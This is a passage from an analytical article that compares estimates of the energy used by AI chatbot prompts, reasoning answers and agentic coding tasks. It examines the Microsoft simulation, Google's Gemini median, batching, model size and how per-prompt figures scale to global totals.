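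Oviedo's team lower the first figure to 1.01 Wh to allow for the 8-bit numbers that efficient services use. But ML.ENERGY also ran the model with 16-bit numbers, so the unadjusted comparison seems fairer. One result is a mean and the other a median, and the prompts were probably different. Differences like these may explain part of the gap, but they are very unlikely to explain most of it.

Neither project made a mistake. AI Energy Score is meant for comparing models, so it makes sense to test them all under the same simple conditions, as official fuel tests do with cars. Its figures may also be realistic for someone who runs a model at home for a single user. But multiplying them by the billions of prompts sent to commercial chatbots gives a misleading total.

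In 2022 researchers measured about 4 Wh per query for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. This is close to de Vries's estimate of 3 Wh, which assumed a model of almost exactly the same size, but it gives that estimate little support because the conditions were so different. De Vries assumed very long answers, while BLOOM, as Epoch AI points out, was running for research purposes with few requests and no batching, so its hardware was nearly idle.

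Estimates may be too high even with some batching. Krupp and colleagues processed prompts in groups of eight, and a 7-billion-parameter model used about 0.9 to 1.1 thousandths of a watt-hour per token. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes about 0.3 Wh, several times what ML.ENERGY measured for a model ten times as large.

The remaining weakness of ML.ENERGY's approach is that it uses measurements of open models to estimate the energy use of the closed models behind chatbots. Pathania and colleagues tried to make this step more reliable by training a program on about 3,000 measurements to predict a prompt's energy from the model's size, speed, chip and a few other features. Its average error was 5 to 7% for models within the size range it was trained on, which ended at 111 billion parameters, and 25 to 32% when it had to predict beyond the sizes in its training data. Errors of that size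 would be acceptable here, but the program requires the model's size and chip as inputs, and outsiders have to guess both for a commercial chatbot.

*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a formula for energy use from the model's internal design, such as its number of layers and the way it stores earlier tokens. Across 13 open models on H100 chips, the formula was off by 12% on average without any adjustment for individual models. But outsiders need a model's design to use the formula, and companies keep the designs of their best models secret. All 13 models are also "dense", meaning they use every parameter for every token, whereas GPT-4o and most other leading models are probably mixtures of experts.

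### Simulating a busy service

Oviedo and colleagues found a way around the question of how many prompts share a server. They took published benchmarks of how many tokens a fully loaded server produces in a second, for all its users together, and divided the server's power by that:

energy in Wh = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × server power in kW × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

The 3.6 converts kilojoules into watt-hours. Suppose the PUE is 1.2, the server draws 7.14 kW (70% of its maximum of 10.2 kW), the answer has 300 tokens, and the server produces 2,400 tokens a second:

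(1.2 ÷ 3.6) × 7.14 × 300 ÷ 2,400 = 0.30 Wh

No single set of inputs describes a whole service, so they ran the formula 10,000 times with different ones. Answer length varied around a median of 300 tokens, power was mostly between 40 and 90% of the maximum, and PUE was mostly between 1.05 and 1.40. The tokens per second came from benchmarks of three open models with more than 200 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and a version of Llama modified by Nvidia. These runs produced their median of 0.31 Wh and its range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh.

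The benchmarks are the main concern among the inputs. For Llama 3.1 405B, two benchmarks report 2,050 and 3,662 tokens a second with the same kind of server and the same input and output lengths. In the worked example, these would give 0.35 and 0.19 Wh. Most of the benchmarks also come from Nvidia, which has an incentive to show its chips at their best. A real service often has to run its servers less full to keep waits short and leave room for sudden increases in demand.

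The 0.31 Wh figure is also easy to misuse because it is a median and leaves out spare servers, quiet hours and the network between servers. Oviedo's team add these only when they calculate totals, by multiplying by 1.31. Their total for a billion ordinary prompts is 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh per prompt, more than twice the median. Most of the difference comes from the minority of long answers, which raise the mean but not the median.

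Oviedo and colleagues conclude that tests under non-production conditions overstate the energy of a prompt by 4 to 20 times. The range comes from setting other people's figures against their own simulation of the same model:

| Model | Estimate without batching (Wh) | Simulated busy service (Wh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (IEA, 2025) | 2.25 | 0.63 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (AI Energy Score) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
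| Mixtral 8x22B (IEA, 2025) | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |

"Overstate" is the right word only if real chatbots run about as efficiently as the simulated service. The best evidence for that is indirect. ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B under load, probably for the accelerators alone. Multiplying this by 1.7, the ratio of total to accelerator energy in Google's data, gives 0.36 Wh, close to the simulation's 0.39 Wh for the same model. So the simulation describes a well-run server quite accurately. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong financial reasons to run their servers that well, but we can only infer from this that they do.

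### What the agreement near 0.3 Wh is worth

Several estimates for an ordinary prompt are now close to 0.3 Wh, as are Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh and Google's of 0.24 Wh. The agreement is a little less impressive once we adjust for the length of the answer, as the last column below does by assuming that energy rises in proportion to output.

| Estimate | Model | Answer (tokens) | Result (Wh) | Result for 300 tokens (Wh) |
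|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o | 500 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o | 300 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Three large open models | 300 (median) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| ML.ENERGY, multiplied by 1.7 | Llama 3.1 405B | 367 (average) | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The two estimates for GPT-4o, which looked 40% apart, differ by a factor of more than two. That is still small compared with the fortyfold gap between the two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B. The table leaves out the estimates from Altman and Google because neither gave the length of an answer.

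The estimates also share assumptions and sources. The first three all assume servers with H100-class chips and a maximum draw of about 10 kW. Epoch AI and Oviedo's team both cite the same research group on the length of chatbot answers. Oviedo's team also cite an earlier Epoch AI article on model sizes to argue that models above 200 billion parameters are a fair stand-in for GPT-4o. If Epoch AI misjudged the size of GPT-4o, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. Altman may have taken the 0.34 Wh from Epoch AI as well. Google's metered figure and the measurements of open models deserve the most weight because they depend least on the other estimates.

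Some of these estimates come from people with an interest in a low number. Altman runs OpenAI, Elsworth's team works for Google and measured Google's own product, and the simulation's authors all work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and has supplied OpenAI with computing power. That is a good reason to check their figures. The Microsoft team made this fairly easy by using open models and public data. Google's figure is harder to check, but ML.ENERGY's measurements, made outside the chatbot companies, also suggest a low number.

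Prices provide another check that doesn't depend on anyone's statement about energy. At $2 an hour per chip, a server with eight H100s costs $16 an hour to rent. A company that sells Llama 3.1 405B at $3.50 per million tokens has to produce at least about 1,270 tokens a second on that server to cover the rent. Using that speed in the formula above, with the other inputs unchanged, gives an upper limit of 0.56 Wh for a 300-token answer. The limit is rough, because such companies also charge for input tokens and some may sell at a loss. But at 3 Wh per answer, they would recover only about a fifth of the rent.

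This evidence is strong for one kind of prompt, a typed question that a large model from 2024 or early 2025 answers in a few hundred tokens on a busy commercial service. Such a prompt typically uses a few tenths of a watt-hour, probably between 0.15 and 0.6. The typical figure could be somewhat higher at a company with half-empty servers, and the mean is higher than the typical figure either way. De Vries's estimate of 3 Wh is at least five times too high for such a prompt.

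The case doesn't extend to the chatbots of late 2026. Newer chips should have lowered the energy per token. In one industry benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues cite, a Blackwell chip produced about three times as many tokens a second as an H100, though it also draws more power. But larger models and longer reasoning increase the energy per prompt, and we can't tell from these estimates which effect has been larger.

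Prompts have changed too. The simulation assumed 500 input tokens, but the median in agentic work is about 68,000, according to Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues. A formula that counts only output tokens would badly underestimate the energy used by a prompt that long. To update the 0.3 Wh estimate for a current chatbot, an outsider would need to know how many tokens its servers now produce per second and how many tokens an average prompt involves, including the reasoning that users never see.

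## How model size, answer length and serving efficiency change the figure

A prompt's energy use is the number of tokens it involves multiplied by the average energy per token. The energy per token depends mostly on the model's size and how fully the operator loads its servers, and either can change it more than tenfold. The number of tokens varies even more. Hausfather, writing in Skeptical Science, puts an ordinary chat exchange at about a thousand tokens, while his own requests to Claude Code averaged 2.9 million.

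### Large and small models

Larger models use more energy because the chip must fetch more parameters and do more arithmetic for every token. Willison reproduces two figures that *MIT Technology Review* published in 2025 for Meta's models. A response took 114 joules (0.03 Wh) with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh) with Llama 3.1 405B. The larger model has 51 times as many parameters and used 59 times as much energy.

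Size seems to matter less among small models. Niu and colleagues measured a 7.3-fold rise in energy per token between Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Energy therefore rose more slowly than the parameter count, which rose 70-fold, although they describe it as rising faster. A likely reason for the slower rise is that a very small model leaves much of a server with four H100 chips unused.

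The simulation by Oviedo and colleagues allows a fairer comparison, because all the models run on similar hardware and their answers have the same median length of 300 tokens. The speeds below come from the benchmarks used in the simulation.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) | Server speed (tokens per second) | Median energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
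| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 | 39 | 21,400 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 70 | 14,600 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 2,050 to 3,660 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 1,300 | 0.63 |

The two Llama models are dense, and the larger one has 5.8 times as many parameters and uses 4.3 times as much energy. Mixtral 8x22B is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer has eight alternative blocks of parameters (experts) and a small router picks two of them for each token. Mixtral has twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B but uses a third less energy.

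DeepSeek-R1 is also a mixture of experts, and it uses about as many parameters per token as Mixtral, yet its median prompt takes ten times as much energy. One reason is that the chips have to hold all the experts in memory, though each token uses only a few. Stored as 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek-R1's parameters fill 671 GB of the 800 GB on ten H100s. That leaves little room for users' KV caches, so the server can handle fewer prompts at once. Mixtral's parameters fill only 141 GB of the 640 GB on eight chips. The software for DeepSeek's design was also new when Nvidia ran the benchmark, so the gap may have narrowed since.

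Developers can also make the model itself smaller through distillation, which cuts energy use five- to tenfold, according to research that Oviedo and colleagues cite. Smaller models also make batching easier. Elsworth and colleagues explain that Google can process more prompts at once with its distilled models, Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite, without making users wait longer.

The gap between Anthropic's large and small models may be similar. Hausfather cites a tool that infers energy use from prices. It estimates about 2 joules per token for the large Opus models and 0.3 for the small Haiku models. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic's profit margins may differ between the two.

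Lower numerical precision saves energy because the chip has less data to fetch. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, half as much as a 16-bit one. Niu and colleagues found that 8-bit numbers cut the energy per token of Llama 3.1 405B by about 30%. Oviedo's team collected somewhat better results, with 1.4 to 2.4 times as many tokens per second on an H100. Efficient services already use 8-bit numbers, so further savings would have to come from formats with fewer bits. Oviedo's team expect these to raise speeds by another 1.5 to 3 times, if the answers stay as good.

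### Sharing a server

Batching can matter more than any of these changes to the model. Take the server in Oviedo and colleagues' formula, which draws 7.14 kW, in a building with a PUE of 1.2. If it writes a 300-token answer for one user at 50 tokens a second, the answer takes six seconds:

7.14 kW × 6 seconds ÷ 3.6 × 1.2 = 14.3 Wh

If 48 people use the server at once and each still gets 50 tokens a second, the server generates 2,400 tokens a second in total. Each answer then uses a forty-eighth as much energy, or 0.30 Wh.

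The real difference is smaller, because a server draws less power when serving one user than when serving 48. But even at the 2.7 kW that Oviedo's team assume for an idle server, the single user's answer would take 5.4 Wh, 18 times as much as an answer from the server shared by 48 users.

Most of the energy saving from batching comes from the first few dozen users. When Niu and colleagues increased the batch from 32 prompts to 1,024, energy per token fell only two- to threefold, and most models gained little beyond 256. By then the energy used to fetch the parameters is already shared among many users, but the chip still has to do each user's arithmetic and read each user's KV cache, and batching can't reduce that work.

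Batches are only large when enough people are using the model. Oviedo's team assume that a server draws 11.3 kW at full load and that its power falls in a straight line to 2.7 kW when idle. Each prompt would therefore use about 24% more energy at half load than at full load, and about three times as much at a tenth of full load. Elsworth and colleagues found that a few Gemini prompts use far more energy than the rest, partly because some of them go to models with low utilisation. Google limits the problem by moving models between machines as demand changes.

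Operators have several other ways to save energy:

- **Caching.** All large services use a KV cache. Newer methods compress it or keep it for later requests, and Oviedo and colleagues cite speed gains of 2 to 15 times from them. The gains come mainly with long inputs or answers, so they matter little for a short question.
- **Speculative decoding.** A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft is right, the chip has fetched the large model's parameters once for several tokens. Tests show speeds two to three times higher, but the gain is probably smaller on a busy server, where the arithmetic units have less spare time for checking drafts.
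- **Separate chips for prefill and decode.** Reading the input and writing the answer strain a chip in different ways, so operators can choose and tune machines for each. This raises output by 1.4 to 2.3 times in the work that Oviedo's team cite.
- **Routing.** A small program sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. In one study, this cut costs two- to fourfold while keeping 97% of the quality.

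These gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total saving. For example, two methods that both reduce the time a chip spends waiting for memory will save less together than their separate results suggest.

### Running a model at home

Running a model on your own computer is not necessarily greener than using a data centre. It avoids the energy used by cooling systems and spare servers, but a home computer serves one person, so all the energy needed to fetch the parameters for each token goes into that person's answer rather than being shared among several users.

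Adolf calculated energy use from measurements Apple published in October 2026. A Mac Studio desktop with the M5 Ultra chip drew up to 300 watts and generated 19.69 tokens a second with a dense 27-billion-parameter model. That is about 15 joules per token, or 2.1 Wh for a 500-token answer. The older M3 Ultra was slower but drew less power, so it used almost the same energy per token.

In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, a data centre would need about 0.15 Wh for a 500-token answer from Llama 3.1 70B, a model more than twice as large as the one on the Mac. The Mac's 2.1 Wh is 14 times as high. This gap is somewhat inflated because Adolf used the Mac's peak power and Apple ran the model with 16-bit numbers. Adolf expects 4-bit numbers to cut the energy three- to fourfold. Even then, the Mac would use about four times as much as the data centre.

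A computer at home can still use less energy than a commercial chatbot if it runs a much smaller model. If energy per token is proportional to the data the chip reads, a model with 8 billion 4-bit parameters would use about 0.09 Wh for 300 tokens at the Mac's rate. That is less than the 0.24 Wh of a median Gemini prompt, though the answer would probably be worse. The saving comes from the model's smaller size. A data centre would use even less energy for a response from a model of that size, about 0.03 Wh by *MIT Technology Review*'s figures.

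### Long inputs, long answers and reasoning

A long input leaves a server less time to generate answers because it has more text to process. In one benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues used, a server running Llama 3.1 405B generated about 3,660 tokens a second with 500-token inputs but only 579 with 5,000-token inputs, though the answers also differed in length. By their formula, a 500-token answer would take about 0.33 Wh with the shorter input and 2.1 Wh with the longer one. Processing ten pages of pasted text could therefore use several times as much energy as generating the answer. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates, gives a similar figure of 2.9 Wh for a chat about a long document.

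Long answers increase energy use even more. For a median answer of 5,000 tokens, the simulation gives 3.91 Wh, with half of the results between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. That is 13 times the energy of an ordinary prompt, for about 17 times as many output tokens.

The 3.91 Wh estimate is probably too low for a service with the same models and chips. Oviedo's team assumed that a server runs at the same speed however long the answer is, but the KV cache grows with every token, so the chip has more data to read and can serve fewer users at once. ML.ENERGY's measurements are consistent with this. On newer B200 chips, DeepSeek-V3 used 3.32 Wh for answers that averaged about 9,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, which has the same underlying design, used 7.45 Wh for answers of about 11,300 tokens. R1's answers were 26% longer but took 2.2 times as much energy, although the two tests may have differed in other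 ways.

Few people want a 5,000-token reply (almost 4,000 words). Most answers this long come from reasoning models, and users may see only the last few hundred tokens. Two replies that look alike on screen can therefore differ more than tenfold in energy use.

The IEA's 2026 report compares several kinds of task. Its figures cover only the electricity used by the accelerators.

| Task | Accelerator energy (Wh) |
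|---|---|
| Text from a medium-sized model | 0.05 |
| Text from a large mixture of experts | 0.31 |
| Agentic task without reasoning | 1.14 |
| Text from the medium-sized model with reasoning | 7.6 |
| Agentic task with reasoning | 50 |

The medium-sized model is a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Its apparent 150-fold increase in energy use with reasoning switched on is misleading for ordinary chat. The 0.05 Wh figure without reasoning comes from AI Energy Score, whose result for Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, was 1.72 Wh. The 0.05 Wh is most likely so low because the answers were only a few tokens long. *TokWatt* lists almost the same value, 0.053 Wh, for generating ten tokens. Energy use with reasoning is about four times the 1.72 Wh result, which is close to Oviedo and colleagues' estimate that switching reasoning off can cut energy use by a factor of five or more.

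Ritchie treats 0.05 Wh as the figure for a medium-length text query and finds that it agrees well with the companies' figures. If the answers were that short, the agreement is a coincidence, because running queries without batching raised AI Energy Score's result and the short answers lowered it.

### Agents

An agent rereads all its earlier work at every step, as a chatbot does in a long conversation. If it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 more, then after 20 steps it has added 40,000 tokens but read 580,000. Doubling the number of steps to 40 more than triples the total read, to almost 2 million.

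*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested agents running on eight leading models on a standard set of real software problems. The agents used far more tokens than a conversation about code or a single attempt at a problem, and most of the increase came from input tokens. Hausfather reports that the study put agents' token use at roughly a thousand times that of an ordinary chat.

Energy use rises less than that, because the service keeps most of the earlier text in the KV cache. In the programming sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) examined, stored text made up 94.8% of all tokens, close to the 96% in Hausfather's logs. The study counted stored and new tokens separately, and its energy estimate was about 25 times that of EcoLogits, a common tool for estimating AI's footprint. The study also estimated that starting each task in a new session would cut energy use by about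 60%, since most of the stored text came from earlier tasks.

No AI company has published how much energy it takes to reread a stored token. Hausfather assumes it takes a tenth of the energy of processing a new input token, with a range from a hundredth to a quarter. With the default values from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, rereading the roughly 3.1 billion stored tokens in Hausfather's logs would use about 10 kWh at a hundredth, 100 kWh at a tenth and 250 kWh at a quarter. This assumption could account for most of Hausfather's range of 70 to 330 kWh.

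Hausfather's median session used an estimated 15 or so times as much energy as Couch's, but it also involved 17 times as many tokens (ten million against 592,000), so their estimates of energy per token are close.

Other estimates differ much more. A calculator by the writer Andy Masley gives about 459 Wh for a session of 100,000 tokens, more than 60 times Couch's energy per token. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) starts from another study's figure of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens, 1,500 output tokens and a lot of reasoning. It assumes that an output token uses six times as much energy as an input token, which works out to about 11 Wh per thousand output tokens, compared with a default of 0.96 Wh in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. One possible reason is that the 33.8 Wh includes the energy used for hidden reasoning, but the 1,500 output tokens don't include the reasoning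 tokens.

The IEA's estimate of 50 Wh for an agentic task with reasoning is also uncertain, because the agency extrapolated it from results for a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming a job of four to six calls. Ritchie suggests doubling the figure to cover the rest of the data centre. The result is probably too high for such a small job on a busy service, because the underlying tests were run without batching. But many programming tasks take dozens of calls, which would use more energy.

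*TokWatt* estimates that a task delegated to an agent uses 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, and that a programming session uses 321 Wh. These figures add little independent support because they seem to come from the same few people's estimates. The 150 Wh figure and its range match Hausfather's, and 321 Wh is almost exactly halfway between Couch's median session and Hausfather's.

The way people set up agents also affects energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared set-ups of increasing complexity on software tasks. The simplest used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the most complex never used the least.

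A substantial job for a programming agent probably uses tens to hundreds of watt-hours, roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much as a typical chat prompt. The evidence for this estimate is much weaker than for chat, because it comes from a few users' logs and assumptions about energy per token.

### How fast the figure is falling

According to Elsworth and colleagues, the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Better models account for a factor of 23 and better use of the machines for a factor of 1.4. The researchers attribute the gains to methods such as mixtures of experts, distillation, lower precision and speculative decoding, but they don't say how much each contributed.

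A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh means the median Gemini prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. That is more than twice de Vries's old estimate for ChatGPT, which was too high for an efficient service by early 2025. So part of the improvement may reflect how inefficient Gemini was at the start, and Google can't repeat that part of the gain.

Google's way of finding the median could also exaggerate the change. Because the team ranks models rather than individual prompts, the median can jump when traffic shifts from one model to another. For example, a chatbot might have a small model that uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and a large one that uses 5 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rose from 45% to 55%, the median would fall 21-fold, from 5 Wh to 0.24 Wh, while the mean would fall only from 2.9 to 2.4 Wh. Google hasn't published the mean, so we can't tell whether something similar happened with Gemini.

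The IEA claims more broadly that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but the trends in its full report imply a gain of only about fourfold. The computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year, and the best chips improve by 30 to 40% a year. Better batching and routing could make up the difference in some years, as they may have at Google, but a service can fill its empty servers only once. At a tenfold drop each year, the median Gemini prompt would have used less than 0.01 Wh by November 2026, and no published measurement supports a figure that low.

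Oviedo and colleagues expect a further 8- to 20-fold reduction in energy per prompt from methods that companies already use or could adopt within about one generation of models or chips. They multiply gains of 1.5 from hardware, 2 from serving and 2.5 from models in their cautious case, and 2, 2.5 and 4 in their optimistic case. This would cut the energy for an ordinary prompt from 0.31 Wh to between 0.02 and 0.04 Wh.

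These savings are possible for a service that starts from the simulation's baseline of batching, caching and 8-bit numbers. Google already used distillation and speculative decoding when it measured 0.24 Wh, so it has fewer of these savings left. Companies may also use the gains to run larger models. In July 2026 Ostrovsky judged that growth in model size was outweighing the savings from better hardware and software.

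### Can the median fall while energy per user rises?

A few very large values hardly change a median. Suppose an ordinary prompt uses 0.31 Wh and a long reasoning prompt uses 3.91 Wh, and then all prompts become three times as efficient. An ordinary prompt now uses 0.10 Wh and a long reasoning prompt uses 1.3 Wh. If people start using reasoning for one prompt in ten, the median is still 0.10 Wh, while the mean is 0.22 Wh. That mean is below the original 0.31 Wh, so the added reasoning offsets only part of the efficiency gain.

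Agentic tasks can easily cancel out the energy saved by efficiency gains. If a threefold improvement cut the median prompt to 0.10 Wh, it would also cut a 150 Wh agentic task to 50 Wh. One such task for about every 240 ordinary prompts would still use up the whole saving. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day would reach that point with one agentic task every 12 days. The median would stay at 0.10 Wh despite the added energy use.

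People are moving toward heavier use. Oviedo and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in which reasoning accounts for about half of all tokens. The IEA points out that agents can also keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer, so use is no longer limited by how many replies a person can read in a day.

But energy use may not have risen for most people. According to Ostrovsky, more than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, which do little reasoning. Their energy use may well have fallen since 2024, while that of programmers who run several agents all day has risen enormously. To know whether the average user's energy use has risen, we would need a company to publish its total energy use and its number of users, and no published per-prompt figure comes with both.

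## From one prompt to a national or global total

Google's 0.24 Wh and Microsoft's 0.31 Wh per prompt are both medians, and multiplying a median by the number of prompts usually gives a total that is too low. Suppose a chatbot answers ten prompts, which use these amounts of electricity in watt-hours:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 7.5

Suppose ten prompts use 10 Wh in total. The median, or middle value, is 0.3 Wh, and the mean is 10 Wh divided by ten, or 1 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten would give 3 Wh, which is 70% less than the actual total.

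Real chatbots have the same lopsided pattern. How far the mean exceeds the median depends on the share of long answers, which no chatbot company has published.

### How Google finds its median

Elsworth and colleagues calculate each model's average energy per prompt for a given day and rank the models from lowest to highest. They then count prompts along the list until they reach the halfway point. The average of the model that serves this middle prompt becomes the figure for the median prompt. Here is how that would work for an invented chatbot with three models:

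| Model | Average energy per prompt (Wh) | Share of prompts | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 30% | 30% |
| Medium | 0.24 | 50% | 80% |
| Large | 3.00 | 20% | 100% |

The median prompt goes to the medium model, so the published median is 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.75 Wh, and the large model uses 80% of the electricity. If the large model's prompts used 30 Wh each, the median would stay the same.

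Google's figure is only partly a median, because the medium model's 0.24 Wh is an average over all its prompts, including long ones. If a chatbot ran on a single model, Google's procedure would give the mean. So we can't tell how far the real 0.24 Wh is below Gemini's mean without knowing how Google divides prompts among its models.

Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and these extreme values change a lot over time. They consider the mean "an unrepresentative measure of typical user's impact". A median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but not a typical user's impact, because a user's electricity use over a year is the total for all their prompts, including the occasional long one. Someone who sent the ten prompts above would have used 10 Wh.

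Google cites earlier estimates by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who produced the old 3 Wh estimate under the name Alex de Vries. Both objected to the comparison with their work and pointed out that Google had compared its median with their averages, Calma reported in The Verge article *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*. Ren also criticised the company for not giving the number of words or tokens in the median prompt.

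They are right that the comparison is unfair, but that explains only part of the gap. In the Microsoft team's simulation, the mean is about 1.8 times the median if all prompts are ordinary, and about 4.2 times if one in ten is very long. If Gemini's prompts were similarly skewed, its mean would be between 0.4 and 1.0 Wh, at most a third of 3 Wh. The very long answers and older chips that de Vries-Gao assumed probably account for most of the remaining difference.

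Ren's complaint about missing token counts is harder to answer. Without them, nobody outside Google can tell whether the median prompt is a one-line question or a page of text, or whether answers got shorter during the year in which the figure fell 33-fold.

AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) lists the median as both a strength and a weakness of Google's study, since it describes a typical prompt but doesn't show how much energy heavy ones use. The article also warns against comparing Gemini's 0.24 Wh with the 0.34 Wh that Sam Altman called an average for ChatGPT. If 0.34 Wh is a mean and ChatGPT's prompts are as skewed as the simulation's ordinary ones, ChatGPT's median would be about 0.19 Wh, which is lower than Gemini's.

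### What a billion prompts use

In the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, a billion prompts use 0.73 GWh, compared with the 0.31 GWh obtained by multiplying the median energy per prompt by a billion. Spread over a day, 0.73 GWh is a constant draw of about 30 megawatts.

Their inputs are enough to reconstruct the difference approximately:

0.31 × 1.25 × 1.44 × 1.31 = 0.73

The factor of 1.25 comes from averaging three models. By the team's formula, a median prompt uses about 0.14 Wh with Nvidia's version of Llama, compared with the simulated 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1. The average of these figures is 0.39 Wh, about 25% higher than the median for the three models combined.

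The factor of 1.44 comes from the variation in answer length. The team assumed an exponential distribution, in which longer answers are steadily rarer. Its mean is always 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 430. Together, the mix of models and the variation in length bring the mean to about 0.56 Wh, compared with a median of 0.31 Wh.

The 1.31 is the product of three factors:

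- **Uneven demand (1.08).** The team assumed that demand rises and falls between 50 and 100% of capacity, with an average of 75%. Because servers draw power even when idle, they would use 81% of their full-load electricity to do 75% of the work, or 8% more per prompt.
- **Networking (1.10).** In one of Nvidia's standard data centre designs, the switches that connect the servers take about 8% of the computing equipment's power. The team rounded this up to 10%.
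- **Spare machines (1.10).** This is an allowance for servers that stand by for failures and surges. It is close to Google's own data, in which idle machines account for 10% of a median prompt's energy.

Google's median of 0.24 Wh already includes idle machines, and Google measured it on a service with real, uneven traffic, so multiplying it by 1.31 would be a mistake. To get a total from this figure, we only need to convert the median to a mean.

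The total rises quickly if some prompts are very long. Oviedo's team estimated that a billion prompts would use 1.7 GWh if one in ten were long, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens. The 900 million ordinary prompts account for about 0.66 GWh of that. The 100 million long ones use the other 1.04 GWh, or about 10 Wh each, so a tenth of the prompts uses about 60% of the electricity. Each additional percentage point of long prompts raises the mean by roughly 0.1 Wh per prompt.

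One in ten seems high for ordinary chat in mid-2025. The team chose it to match the share of reasoning tokens in OpenRouter's data, but OpenRouter mostly serves developers, who probably use reasoning more than the average user of a free chatbot does. The figure may be closer to the truth now, if chatbots have started to use reasoning for more questions.

Oviedo and colleagues' best-known total, around 1.2 TWh a year for 10 billion prompts a day, is lower than any of this suggests. It is based on 0.33 GWh per billion prompts, a figure that assumes efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times and includes no prompts from the long group. Without the gains, the total would be 2.7 TWh. If one prompt in ten were long, it would be 2.9 TWh with the gains and 6.2 TWh without them. The 1.2 TWh is reasonable as a forecast for an improved service, but it is not an estimate for the service they simulated.

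They defend their optimism by citing past forecasts that ignored efficiency gains. One from 1999 warned that the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010, when the actual share for data centres peaked at about 2%. That error is a good reason not to multiply today's energy per prompt by the number of prompts in 2035. It matters less for a total for the current year, which depends on efficiency gains that companies have already made.

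### How many prompts people send

The best prompt count, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion a day, is more than a year old. Axios reported it in July 2025, along with about 330 million a day for the United States. OpenAI confirmed the numbers to The Verge, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises an analysis by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, which found about the same number for mid-2025, when ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. That is about 3.6 prompts a day per weekly user.

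OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer count. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing firm's regularly updated collection, still gives 2.5 billion as the latest official figure. The October 2026 update of OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks messages down by topic and age and ranks countries by messages per person, but doesn't give the total.

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If each still sends 3.6 prompts a day, they now send about 3.6 billion prompts a day in total.

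The daily message count could be higher, because people use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Raising everyone's use by 50% would bring the count to 5.4 billion a day. That is probably too high, since many people using ChatGPT in mid-2025 had already been using it for more than six months.

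Prompts to other chatbots are harder to count. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. Anthropic's Claude app had 56 million in the second quarter, according to ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. Both figures are a poor guide to the number of prompts, because a monthly user may open the app only once.

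ChatGPT's market share allows a rough estimate of daily prompts to all AI assistants. Superlines cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 46% of the worldwide audience for AI assistants in May 2026. If prompts were divided in the same way, 3.6 to 5.4 billion ChatGPT prompts a day would imply about 8 to 12 billion for all assistants. The web-traffic firm StatCounter gives ChatGPT 80% of the visits that chatbots send to other websites, which would imply only 4.5 to 7 billion. Neither firm's measure tracks prompts directly, but together they suggest that 10 billion a day, a hypothetical figure when Oviedo's team used it, is now plausible for all chatbots, though perhaps a little high.

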